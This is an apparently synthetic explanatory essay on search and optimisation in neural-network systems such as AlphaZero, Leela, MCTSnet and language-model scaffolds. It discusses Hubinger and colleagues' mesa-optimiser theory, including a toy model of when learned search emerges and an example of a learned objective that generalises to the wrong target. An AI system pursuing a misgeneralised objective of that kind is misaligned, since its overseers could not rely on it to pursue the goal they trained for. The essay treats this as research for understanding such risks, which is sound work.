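# Where optimisation happens in AI systems that combine neural networks with explicit search

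## The places where such a system can search

A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which training sets to useful values. It takes an input, such as a chess position or the beginning of a text, and computes an output, such as a move or the next word. Many AI systems add a search to the network. An ordinary computer program uses the network to propose or score candidate answers, then compares them and returns the best one it has found. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known example, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. Engineers also add search programs to large language models, the networks that write text.

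A network can also learn to search within its own computation. In that case, nobody wrote the search procedure, and it can't easily be read. Two systems may therefore choose equally well among many options but search in quite different parts, so anyone checking what a system is searching for first has to find out where it searches.

A chess player can recognise a position and make the move that experience suggests, without calculating. She can also write out a few lines of play and compare how they end, or have a program explore a tree of continuations.

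Machines do versions of all of these. The engine Leela Chess Zero, trained by AlphaZero's method, contains a network that proposes moves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek note in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that this network plays strongly even without the surrounding search program. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) gives an example of writing lines out. In one position, a language model trained on chess rated a move to d6 highest when it scored the moves directly. A version trained to write out a small search tree, three moves wide and one level deep, found a capture on g6, the only winning move. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, gives an example of a tree-exploring program, from a game between AlphaZero and Stockfish, a leading conventional engine. At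 move 30, AlphaZero's search examined an advance of the c-pawn, but the program eventually pushed the d-pawn.

### What makes a system an optimiser

Someone watching only the board could not tell which of these procedures produced a move. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) had this difficulty in mind when they defined an optimiser in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it internally searches through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, strategies or the like) for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents.

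Hubinger and colleagues give a bottle cap as an example of something that fails the test. It reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no algorithm. The optimiser is the person who searched through possible designs until one held water. Hubinger and colleagues treat image classifiers in the same way. Training has optimised these networks to make few errors, but the networks generally do no optimising themselves.

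Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A program that looks up its moves in a gigantic table, which lists a good move for every chess position, could play exactly the same games as a program that searches, but only the program that searches would be an optimiser. An observer can describe any system as if it pursued a goal, even a brick, whose goal would be to behave like a brick, but this description doesn't show how the system works.

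Applying the definition requires knowing what algorithm a system runs. For a search program, this means reading the code, which is much easier than working out what algorithm a network's millions of weights implement. Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledge that they are assuming search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, and say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

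Whether a system is an optimiser also depends on where its boundary is drawn. AlphaZero as a whole easily meets the definition, because it compares possible moves and scores them by expected result. The network inside AlphaZero takes in one position and returns some numbers, and it may not be an optimiser when considered alone. Hubinger and colleagues use the word mesa-optimiser for a trained network that is itself an optimiser and whose objective came from training rather than from a programmer.

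### Code, text and the forward pass

When the system is in use after training, search can happen in external code, in generated text, or inside a single forward pass of the network.

In external search, which AlphaZero uses, program code outside the network keeps a record of candidates and repeatedly calls the network to propose or score them. A language model can also fill the network's role. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes a common method in which the program first prompts the model for possible next steps in an argument, then prompts it to judge them, and a control algorithm follows the resulting tree. Such methods involve repeated work, since they need many calls to the model and outside code to coordinate them, as *TSLM* (2026) points out. The program keeps the tree in memory, and a programmer can print it.

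A language model can search in the text it generates without such a controller. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The model can therefore write down a candidate, assess it, abandon it and try another within one answer. The chess model that found the capture on g6 works this way. Its developers trained it on search trees written out as text, after which it could score positions, extend lines of play and carry the results back to the starting position within a single call. They call this "internal search", which can mislead because every step appears in the output.

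*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes the same idea for mazes, with training texts that record the steps of A\*, a path-finding algorithm. On small mazes, models that gave the route directly did about as well as smaller models that wrote out the search first. As the mazes grew, the models without a written search fell further behind. Writing out the steps evidently helped the models find routes in that task.

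The remaining place to search is within a forward pass, which is one run of an input through a network's layers to an output. Search is hardest to observe here because the intermediate results are not written out as readable steps. They are activations, long lists of numbers without labels. In the Leela network that Sandmann and colleagues studied, a position passes once through 15 layers to produce move probabilities. If a network searches within a forward pass, the whole search has to fit into its fixed number of layers.

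Following earlier work by Jenner and others on the same network, Sandmann and colleagues found that its activations represent future moves in the correct line and that these representations affect the move it outputs. This is look-ahead, which is weaker than search because a network could follow one promising line several moves forward without comparing it with an alternative. Such a network would not meet the definition of an optimiser.

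A search that runs inside a network can also be designed by people rather than learned. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, a game-playing network whose designers built in a tree search over learned representations of future states. They add that a sufficiently flexible network might learn a similar algorithm without having it built in. A system can also search in more than one place. When Leela plays as a full engine, a tree search outside the network calls a network that is already looking ahead. Similarly, a program can collect several answers from a language model that searches in its own text.

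Training is a separate search from the one at run time. A learning algorithm is an optimiser in the full sense, because it searches for weights that do well on the training objective, but that search is over by the time anyone uses the system. From then on, as Hubinger and colleagues put it, the network's direct output no longer depends on the training objective, only on the weights that training produced. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes the score used in run-time search as a temporary guide, which the program uses to steer the search for one task and then discards without changing the weights. The phrase "the system optimises for winning" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that training selected weights that tend to win, or that the system is currently comparing moves by their chances of winning, and the first can be true without the second.

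### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero's single network has two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy gives every legal move a probability, which is a first guess at how good the move is. The value predicts the result of the game as a number between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win), with 0 for a draw. People often speak of separate policy and value networks because the original AlphaGo had them.

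The search around the network is a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible continuations and spends more effort on the branches that look promising. The name comes from older programs that judged a position by playing fast simulated games to the end. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains that AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which AlphaZero descends, dropped these playouts and used its network's value instead.

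For each move in the tree, the program stores how often the search has tried it (its visit count, n), the average value of the positions reached through it (Q), and the probability the policy initially gave it (the prior, P). The program repeats a cycle called a simulation. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of such methods, lists the phases of this cycle as selection, expansion, evaluation and back-propagation (or back-up).

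1. Selection starts from the position on the board. The program picks the move with the highest selection score, goes to the position that follows, picks again, and continues until it arrives at a position it has not yet examined.
2. In expansion, the program adds this position to the tree together with its legal moves. It needs the rules of the game for this, and people supply them.
3. For the evaluation, the network runs once on the new position. It returns a prior for each move and a value for the position. If the game is over at that point, the rules determine the score and the network's opinion is not needed.
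4. Back-up carries the value to every move on the path that led there. Each visit count goes up by one and each average changes accordingly.

After a fixed number of simulations, 800 per move during training, the program chooses a move based on how often the search visited each available move. In matches it plays the move with the most visits. In training games it picks a move at random, with probability proportional to its visit count, so that the games differ. Visit counts are safer to compare than average values, because a move with only two visits may have a high average by luck.

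Conventional engines such as Stockfish instead used alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides and lets a single position decide the value of a whole branch. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network better, because the network's occasional large errors tend to cancel in an average over many positions, whereas alpha-beta carries the largest error to the top of the tree. This is plausible, but their matches compared whole programs and did not isolate the effect of averaging. The matches do show how selective AlphaZero's search is. In their later and fuller evaluation, it examined about 60,000 chess positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million, and out of 1,000 games it won 155 and lost 6.

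### The selection rule, worked through

Everything in this procedure depends on which moves the program tries next. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) gives the rule in a compact form. For each move the program computes

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

and tries the move with the highest total. N is the number of visits to all moves from the position taken together, n is the number of visits to the move in question, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The first term rewards moves that have turned out well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the policy likes and the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as the move's own visits pile up. In the original AlphaZero c grows slowly as the search goes on, as *AlphaViT* (2024) notes, but a fixed value is enough to see what the rule does.

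Take c = 1.5 and two moves, ignoring all others. Move A has a prior of 0.7 and an average value of 0.40. Move B has a prior of only 0.1, but its average value is 0.55. Suppose that A has had 10 visits and B has had 5, so that N is 15:

- A: 0.40 + 1.5 × 0.7 × √15 / 11 = 0.770
- B: 0.55 + 1.5 × 0.1 × √15 / 6 = 0.647

The program tries A again, even though B has done better so far. The policy's preference outweighs the evidence. Now suppose that A has had 30 visits and B still has 5, so that N is 35:

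- A: 0.40 + 1.5 × 0.7 × √35 / 31 = 0.600
- B: 0.55 + 1.5 × 0.1 × √35 / 6 = 0.698

A's bonus has fallen from 0.370 to 0.200, so the program now selects B. The network's learned preference guides the early choices, and the search then corrects it.

How far the correction goes depends on how long the search runs. If both averages stayed fixed at 0.40 and 0.55 (in a real search every visit changes them), the two moves would have equal visit counts at about 70 each. A search that stopped after 100 simulations would still play A. After 800 simulations, B would have roughly 610 visits and A roughly 190, and the program would play B. The correction also depends on the accuracy of the values. If the network mistakenly produced the 0.55 average and repeated the error throughout the branch, the rule would still send the visits to B.

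### Training on the results of the search

AlphaZero uses the same search to train its network. The weights start out random, so the first games are nonsense. The program plays both sides, running a full search at every position and storing the position with the share of visits each move received. When a game ends, the program scores the final position by the rules and attaches the result to every position stored from that game.

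Training then adjusts the weights by gradient descent, a method that changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces an error. Silver and colleagues define the error as

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the network's predicted value and z is the game's result, so the first term penalises wrong predictions. The second term compares the policy p with the visit shares π and is smallest when the two agree. The last term penalises large weights θ, and its c is a different constant from the c in the selection rule.

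In the example above, a search of 800 simulations would give B a visit share of about 0.76 and A about 0.24. Training on that position would push the policy's probability for B up from 0.1 towards 0.76. In a similar position later, the network would propose B immediately, and the search could use its simulations elsewhere. Training a network to reproduce what a slower procedure found is called distillation. AlphaZero repeats this throughout training. Search improves on the network's predictions, the network is trained on the improved predictions, and the next search starts from the updated network. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues report that the search usually picks much stronger moves than the raw policy, which is why its visit counts are useful training targets.

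A loop like this could get stuck, because a move with a very low prior may never receive enough visits for the search to discover that it is good. The program therefore mixes random noise into the priors at the start of each search in training. For chess, training took 700,000 steps, 44 million games and nine hours on several thousand specialised chips. Leela's developers train their network the same way, using visit counts as the policy target and game results as the value target.

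AlphaZero uses tree search to produce its training data and again whenever the finished program plays. Removing the search from the finished program still leaves a network trained on the results of many millions of searches.

### Evaluators, best-of-n sampling and scaffolds

The evaluator is whatever scores the candidates during a search. In AlphaZero, this is mostly the value output of the network. For language models, it may be a reward model (a network trained to predict how people would rate an answer), a set of tests that code must pass, or a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line.

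The simplest external search for a language model is best-of-n sampling. A program draws n answers to the same question from the model, has an evaluator score each one, and keeps the highest-scoring answer. The answers are generated independently, without a tree. The method still meets the definition of an optimiser, because the program compares candidates by an explicit score, and raising n makes the selection stricter. Self-consistency is a similar method, which *TSLM* lists among those that explore several paths without structured search. The program samples several chains of reasoning and keeps the answer that the most chains reach, using agreement in place of an evaluator.

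A scaffold, or harness, is the code around a language model that supplies tools, memory, retries and selection among attempts. It might pass a command from the model to a computer, return the result as new text, and ask the model to continue. A scaffold that does only this adds no search outside the model, but one that runs several attempts and keeps whichever passes the most tests is searching, with the test suite as evaluator.

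In all these hybrids, people write the search code. AlphaZero's selection rule is one line of arithmetic, and best-of-n sampling needs little more than a loop. The evaluator is usually learned. AlphaZero's programmers wrote the rules that score a finished game, but the network scores nearly every position in the middle of a game. In the tree searches that the survey of agentic models describes, the language model judges the steps it has proposed. Test suites and proof checkers are exceptions, as was the evaluator in the version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played in 2017. It computed a weighted sum of features such as material, king safety and trapped pieces, so a programmer could trace any score back to those features. In AlphaZero, a programmer can follow the arithmetic that selects a move, but the position scores used in that arithmetic come from the network's weights.

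## Theory on whether built-in search removes the need for learned search

Programmers who wrap a tree search around a network can read the search code, but they can't tell whether the network has also learned to search. One might expect that it hasn't, because the program already searches. Hubinger and colleagues suggested something like this in 2019, as part of a theory of when training produces networks that search. The theory begins with a network that has no search program around it.

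### When learning to search pays

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation power in bits. Each bit halves the set of remaining options, so ten bits narrow 1,024 options to one. Training can use this power to tune the network's ready-made responses, or heuristics, or to produce a network that searches for an answer when given a problem. Developers often use far more computation to train a network than to run it. In those cases, Hubinger and colleagues expect training to do most of the optimisation and produce a network of well-tuned heuristics.

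They expect the balance to shift when a task is very varied. Heuristics have to cover every situation that might come up, whereas a search only has to find a good action in the present one. Their formula for this is

x* = argmax [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]

- N is the number of different situations, or instances, that the task contains. Each is assumed to need a completely different policy.
- P is the total optimisation power that training supplies, in bits. It is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
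- x is the number of bits of search that the trained network performs for itself in each instance.
- f(x) is the part of P that training must spend to get a network capable of x bits of search.
- x* is the best choice of x, and "argmax" means the value of x that makes the expression in brackets as large as possible.

Any optimisation that training does not use on f(x) goes into heuristics and is divided among the N instances. The network can apply all x bits of its own search to each instance.

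Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. As an example, suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x², so that each further bit of learned search uses more of P than the last. A small increase in x adds the same amount to the total directly, but reduces the heuristics' contribution by 2x/N times that amount. The two effects balance when x is N/2.

| Instances (N) | Best learned search (x*) | Total bits per instance | Total without learned search |
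|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 40 | 20 | 35 | 25 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 10 |

Learning to search adds little to the total with ten instances but raises it by two fifths with 40. In the last row, setting x to N/2, or 50, would require 2,500 bits, but training provides only 1,000. x is therefore limited to the square root of 1,000, which leaves no bits for heuristics.

Gradient descent might not find a search algorithm even where one would improve performance. Its steps are small, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that a large part of an optimisation algorithm may have to be in place before performance improves at all. To model part of this difficulty, suppose that any learned search uses 300 bits before it does anything useful, so that f(x) becomes 300 + x². With ten instances, a network with 5 bits of search now reaches a total of 72.5, against 100 for heuristics alone.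 With 40 instances, search still does slightly better, with 27.5 against 25.

### Objections to the model

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications. They also published the argument as a forum post, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, where commenters questioned several of its assumptions.

One reader brought up pre-training, in which developers train a model on broad data before adapting it to particular tasks. Having more tasks seems to make the shared training more valuable, but the formula predicts the opposite. The reader's example was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that did well on many tasks with a single way of predicting text. The likely explanation is that those tasks do not need completely different policies. If 40 instances fall into ten groups and one policy serves each group, N is effectively 10, and x* drops from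 20 to 5. Counting chess positions would likewise greatly overstate N, because a great many of them call for similar play.

Another reader objected to the assumption that f(x) is independent of the task, which rested on the idea that optimisation is a general algorithm that looks much the same everywhere. The reader argued that an efficient search needs built-in knowledge of its domain. For instance, finding the longest path through a network of links is hard in general but easy if the links run one way and never form a loop. One of the authors agreed to weaken the assumption to relative independence. The reader still thought that the difficulty of learning to search varies more between tasks than the amount of search required.

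The commenters also disagreed about whether a large enough collection of heuristics could reach any level of performance without search. One of them invented a game to show that it could not. Two players take turns adding A or B to a string of text, and after each turn the hash function SHA-256 scrambles the string into a new one. After ten turns, the first bit of the result decides the winner. A program can search all 1,024 possible games, but there is no visible pattern from which to learn a heuristic. The defender of heuristics accepted the example and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but said they did not yet know how to define these. I don't expect chess or Go to resemble this game very closely, because networks recognise good moves well in both.

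### Short programs and fixed budgets

Hubinger and colleagues' second argument for learned search is based on compression. A list of every turn through a long maze takes up more space than a general procedure for solving mazes. If training favours simple networks, it may therefore favour a network that searches, even when that network is trained on only one maze.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) disputes this. Human programmers like short programs and often don't mind if they run slowly. Gradient descent has to work with a fixed number of layers, a fixed amount of arithmetic per layer and fixed memory, so a search uses up computation that could have gone into better heuristics. The post makes an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes, where heuristics offer no shortcut and a preference for simplicity could favour search.

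Hubinger and colleagues, like the other side, expect a penalty on program length to favour learned search and a penalty on running time to discourage it. The two sides disagree about which penalty has the stronger effect in real training, and neither has measurements to settle the question.

### What hard-coded search is supposed to change

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building search into a system could reduce the benefit of learning it. If MCTS already does much of the optimisation a task requires, the network has less optimisation left to do.

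They also think built-in search gives people more control over the objective. Training normally scores a network on its outputs, so it cannot directly set the objective of a search that the network has learned. If people write the search themselves, they can train a separate component to predict the reward and have the search use its predictions. Training then corrects a bad prediction even if it would have led to a good action. In AlphaZero, for example, training on game results corrects the value network when it overrates a position, even if the program still finds the best move there.

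Building search into a system does not determine what its learned objective will favour outside the training data. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. A reward predictor trained on those mazes could have learned to score either doors or red things highly, since both would fit the data perfectly. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, even a flawless search program might then steer the agent towards the wrong thing.

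### Adding external search to the toy model

The claim that hard-coded search reduces the benefit of learned search sounds obvious, but it does not follow from the formula. Hubinger and colleagues do not include external search in their model. The extension worked out here adds a fixed number of bits, h, which the search program contributes in every instance:

(P − f(x)) / N + x + h

Since h does not depend on x, it raises the total without changing x*, the best value of x. With 40 instances and an h of 10, the total rises from 35 to 45, and x* is still 20. The external search therefore helps the system but does not change the incentive to learn search.

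A performance target would change the result. Suppose training only needs to reach 35 bits per instance. Without external search, the network needs all 20 bits of its own search. With an h of 10, the heuristics supply 25 bits and the program supplies the other 10, so the network needs no search of its own. With an h of 5, the network needs about 5.9 bits of search.

Even then, training could still produce a network that searches, though it wouldn't need to. When h is 10, every feasible amount of learned search also meets the target, so training would favour a network without learned search only under some further pressure, such as a preference for simpler or faster networks.

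The claim also holds if the two searches overlap completely, so that only the larger of x and h counts. With 40 instances and an h of 12, the system gets 37 bits without learned search and at most 35 with enough learned search to surpass the program. Whether external search displaces learned search therefore depends on how much the two overlap and on what training rewards.

### The argument over AlphaZero

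People discussing these systems online have disagreed about whether a network inside a tree search would also learn to search. One participant in a discussion of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, doubted it because the system already had a planner, so there seemed to be no incentive to learn another, and because the network did not seem capable of anything so complicated. Another replied that gradient descent could in principle produce a search there, and that this would be more likely if the value network learned to predict the results of games played with tree search. The sceptic conceded the point. AlphaZero does train its value output on such games.

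A similar exchange took place in the comments under *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*. One of its authors suspected that AlphaZero's policy network already did some searching and would have to do more to match the full program on its own. The commenter who defended heuristics suspected that if the current network was doing something like a tree search, a larger one trained in the same way would stop, because it would have room for more heuristics. An experiment with larger networks could in principle decide between the two views, since they imply opposite results.

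In a reply to a comment on *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, its author was less certain about AlphaZero than about other systems. The author still expected the policy network not to search, but noted that it is "literally trained to imitate the outcome of a search" and might therefore fail in similar ways.

AlphaZero's training method is a serious problem for the argument that a second planner has no use. The toy model assumes that training rewards the whole system's performance, including what external search contributes. AlphaZero's training instead rewards the network's own predictions, which the network has to make without help from the search tree.

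In the earlier example, training pushed the policy's probability for move B towards the visit share that the search had produced. The external search made the network's task harder here, not easier, and a network that could carry out part of the search internally would have a smaller error.

However, training rewards only the prediction, not the method used to reach it. If similar positions have come up often enough, the network can learn to recognise that B is good without examining any continuation. The look-ahead in Leela's network does not settle the question either, because it is weaker than search.

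### Does the whole system pursue its reward?

A related dispute is over what the combined system optimises. AlphaZero's reward is the result of the game, but its tree search mostly uses the value network's prediction of that result. Some commenters conclude that the system optimises a learned estimate rather than directly optimising its reward. That estimate might track winning, or it might track something that correlated with winning in training, such as capturing pieces. These commenters would accept that the system optimises reward if most of the optimisation came from searching on the reward itself.

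Their opponents regard the network as a store of earlier search results that saves the program from repeating work. They argue that as the tree grows, it reaches more finished games, which the rules score correctly, and that in the limit the errors in the network's estimates stop mattering. They also note that a program that is ahead will give up pieces or territory to make a win safer, as one would expect if it were optimising for winning rather than for the margin.

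The argument from the limit holds for a search that keeps exploring every move, but AlphaZero stops long before reaching that limit. Each simulation adds at most one new position, so 800 simulations add at most 800. In the middle of a chess game, few of these positions are likely to be finished games, while near a forced checkmate many may be. In practice, AlphaZero's objective is therefore a mixture of real results and the network's estimates, in proportions that vary by position.

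A value network that had learned to predict wins accurately would also produce the safe style of play, so that style does not settle the dispute. The opponents are right that training moves the network's estimates closer to real results, but the weights are fixed once training ends. After that, only the finished games in the search tree can correct a mistaken estimate.

### Designs between written and learned search

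In the systems described so far, the search program and the network are separate parts. Several other designs mix them, which makes it harder to say how much of the search was written by people.

TreeQN is a game-playing network that uses a built-in tree search to estimate the long-run reward of each available action. The designers fixed the shape of the tree, but training supplies its contents, including states that a person could not look up. Hubinger and colleagues describe TreeQN as an optimiser by design.

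MCTSnet leaves more to training. In *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018) kept the basic cycle of MCTS but replaced its hand-written rules with small networks. Each position in the tree has a memory vector (a list of numbers) instead of a visit count and an average value.

1. A simulation starts at the current position, and a learned policy uses the memory vectors to choose which branch to follow.
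2. When the simulation reaches a new position, an embedding network creates a memory vector for it.
3. A backup network then works back up the branch and updates each position's vector from the one below. It can learn to ignore what comes up from a branch.
4. After a set number of simulations, a readout network turns the vector at the starting position into probabilities for the available actions.

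Guez and colleagues trained all the parts of MCTSnet together to predict the right action in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Ordinary gradient descent works for most of the system, but not for the choice of branch, which is a discrete decision. For that, they used a reinforcement learning method that strengthens choices which lead to a confident, correct answer. With small numbers of simulations, MCTSnet clearly outperformed the standard MCTS programs they compared it with.

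MCTSnet's training objective also differs from AlphaZero's. Guez and colleagues observe that developers usually train an evaluation function without regard to how the search will combine its outputs. In MCTSnet, the error depends on the search's final answer, so training can take account of what the search contributes. This is closer to the toy model's assumption than AlphaZero's training is, so the argument that built-in search makes further learned search unnecessary is more likely to apply to MCTSnet.

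The drawback is that MCTSnet's search is harder to interpret. A programmer can still print which positions it visited, because it moves between them using the real rules of the puzzle. But the memory vectors are unlabelled, and nothing in the design requires them to contain a score. The objective may therefore not appear anywhere as a single number, even though the program is structured like a tree search.

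MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, also uses a tree search written by people, but its network learns how the hidden state changes after each move. The search runs over these learned states instead of positions generated from the rules. People can therefore read the search code to see which sequences of moves the program considered, but not what it predicted would happen after them. One commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* had stressed that AlphaZero's search can rely on a perfect simulator. Without one, a search can go wrong because its model is wrong, even if its code and scoring are sound.

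### Selection and control

The disagreement about learned search is partly about what should count as search. *Selection vs Control* (Abram Demski, 2019), as summarised in the Alignment Newsletter, separates two kinds of optimisation. Selection examines options and picks one that scores well. Control steers towards a result without being able to try the options separately. For example, a heat-seeking missile corrects its course as it flies but cannot test every path to its target first.

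Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser covers selection. AlphaZero's tree search is a clear case of selection, but its policy network steers the search towards promising moves, so something like control operates inside it. This shows why Demski does not treat selection and control as cleanly separate.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* uses the same distinction and treats search as a matter of degree, depending on how many candidates a process evaluates. By that measure, a person who considers a few dozen possibilities and relies mostly on analogy is not searching very much. A commenter on the post preferred to define search more broadly, as any general method that takes in an objective and returns a plan that does well on it. A network could meet only the broader definition, so two people could agree on everything it computes and still disagree about whether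 it searches.

The 2022 post's argument about hard-coded search applies only to selection. The post allows that gradient descent may still produce networks that represent outcomes and steer towards them, as a thermostat does in a very simple way. Rohin Shah, commenting on Demski's post in the newsletter, thought that most of what people call intelligence is closer to this kind of control. If he is right, a hard-coded search program could remove every reason for a network to compare alternatives internally, and the network might still pursue a goal that nobody chose.

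## Experiments that remove external search or train it into the network

The argument over AlphaZero was partly about how much its network contributes to its play when combined with tree search. Experimenters can measure this in two ways. In an ablation, they switch off the search in a finished system and see how much worse the network plays alone. In a distillation experiment, they train a network to reproduce a search's results and see how much of the search's strength it keeps. AlphaZero's training already distils its search into the network, so switching off the search in the finished program serves as both experiments.

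Most of these experiments measure strength with Elo ratings, which come from the results of games. If one player's rating is D points above another's, its expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, points out that adding the same constant to every rating changes no prediction. A player with 3,000 points therefore doesn't have 60% of the strength of a player with 5,000. Only the difference means anything. Elo also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C, which is false in games like rock-paper-scissors.

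### Early results in Go and Hex

The comparisons within each system in the experiments from 2017 to 2024 are still informative, although the results are out of date as a guide to how well programs play. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues entered their program in a tournament with and without search. The full program searched for five seconds per move and reached a rating of 5,185. The raw network, which played the move it gave the highest probability, reached 3,055.

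Taken literally, a gap of 2,130 Elo points means that the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, which is too rare to check in a tournament. Five seconds also gave the search time for many thousands of simulations, even with a larger and slower network, since a smaller version of AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 in about 0.4 seconds.

Even without search, the raw network was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. AlphaGo Fan combined its neural networks with a tree search on 176 graphics processors. It had a rating of 3,144 in the same tournament, so it would have scored only about 0.63 per game against the raw network. Adding search to the raw network still raised its rating by over 2,000 points.

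Jones measured how far training and search can replace each other in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved copies of each at intervals. Saved copies then played on the largest board with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes. A one-node tree contains only the current position, so the network plays without looking ahead.

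A program trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the computation per move, and this ratio held all the way down to a single node. If evaluating a position still took the same amount of computation, replacing a 64-node search with a single node would take about 34 times as much training computation.

Jones had assumed that computation during play was much cheaper than computation during training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones then explained that training has to prepare for every position, while a search only has to deal with the current one, which is close to the reasoning behind Hubinger and colleagues' formula.

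Replacing search with more training reduces total compute only if the system plays enough moves. Suppose a training run uses as much compute as a million searches. Ten times as much training uses the compute of nine million more searches and cuts the compute for each later search by fourteen fifteenths, so total compute is lower only after about 9.6 million moves.

Jones also found that doubling a player's computation let it win about two thirds of its games. The same win rate occurs in a toy game where each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number wins, which is the simplest form of best-of-n sampling. Jones says the match may be a coincidence.

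*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros later found that strength in Connect Four and Pentago rises similarly with training computation. Their result concerns training, however, and Jones's estimate of the rate at which training computation can be traded for search comes only from Hex.

### Chess networks that imitate an engine

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested distillation directly in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They collected positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, with a limit of 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves and took the equivalent of about 8,864 days on a single engine. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict the score from the position and the move.

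This network reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles had starting positions in the training data, so memorised positions can't explain the result. But the network was weaker than the Stockfish engine it imitated, with a rating of 2,299 to Stockfish's 2,711 in a tournament among programs. That gap gives it an expected score of about 0.09 per game against Stockfish.

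The same tournament included AlphaZero and Leela, each with and without tree search:

| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Ruoss and colleagues warn against reading much into comparisons between different programs, because the programs differed in their training and in the information they had about the game. Within a row, the main difference is how the program uses its network. AlphaZero's policy network without search was rated 693 Elo points below AlphaZero with search, and the gap for Leela was 566. Leela's policy network alone would still be expected to score about a quarter of the points against AlphaZero with search.

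The middle column still involves some search. A value network only scores positions, so to choose a move, a program has to try each legal move, have the network score the result, and take the best. That is an external search one move deep. Ruoss and colleagues' own network works in much the same way, running once for every legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, before program code picks the highest score. They describe the method as using no explicit search, meaning it does not explore a tree of continuations. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the network and the loop around it together are still an optimiser.

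Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks to name the best chess move in a single run, without scoring each legal move in turn. Such a network solved 65.7% of a set of puzzles, while one that scored every move solved 83.3%. They suspected that the difference came mainly from the data, because each position supplies many scored moves but only one best move. A comparison with equal amounts of data largely confirmed this, so scoring the moves in turn may itself contribute little.

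In winning positions, several moves would share the top score, and the network, which had no memory of its earlier moves, could switch between plans without ever finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues solved this by bringing back Stockfish. When the five best moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%, the program checked this with Stockfish and played Stockfish's choice. The network therefore achieved its 2,895 rating with a little external search to finish won games.

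### One model with and without search

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (ICML 2025) contains a fuller comparison. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters only on text about board games. Given a position, the model lists moves and predicts each one's chance of winning. It can also work out the position after a move and recognise when a game is over. The chess scores in its training data came from Stockfish, so the model had already learned from the results of a search before the experiments began.

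Schultz and colleagues tested the model alone and then as the network inside an MCTS program. They estimated its external Elo, meaning its rating on a scale that chess engines already use:

| Simulations per move | External Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 2,923 |
| 100 | 2,988 |
| 250 | 3,088 |
| 500 | 3,131 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 |
| 2,000 | 3,209 |

These figures come from a tournament with its own rating scale, on which 100 simulations added 68 points and 2,000 added 340. Those gains correspond to expected scores of 0.60 and 0.88 against the model alone. The program evidently keeps most of its chess strength without tree search.

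Schultz and colleagues warn that their external rating estimates are inaccurate for the versions with search, because they tied the scale to Stockfish's ratings in blitz, a fast form of chess, and their own search is too slow to play blitz. The internal gains don't depend on the blitz scale, but they also don't account for thinking time, so they measure how good the moves were and not whether the program could have found them in time.

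The balance was different in other games. The internal scale sets a crude tree search, which uses random playouts and no network, at zero:

| Player | Chess | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude search, 100 simulations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model alone | 1,317 | 98 | 713 |
| Model with 100 simulations | 1,435 | 342 | 884 |
| Model with 500 simulations | 1,592 | 445 | 1,048 |

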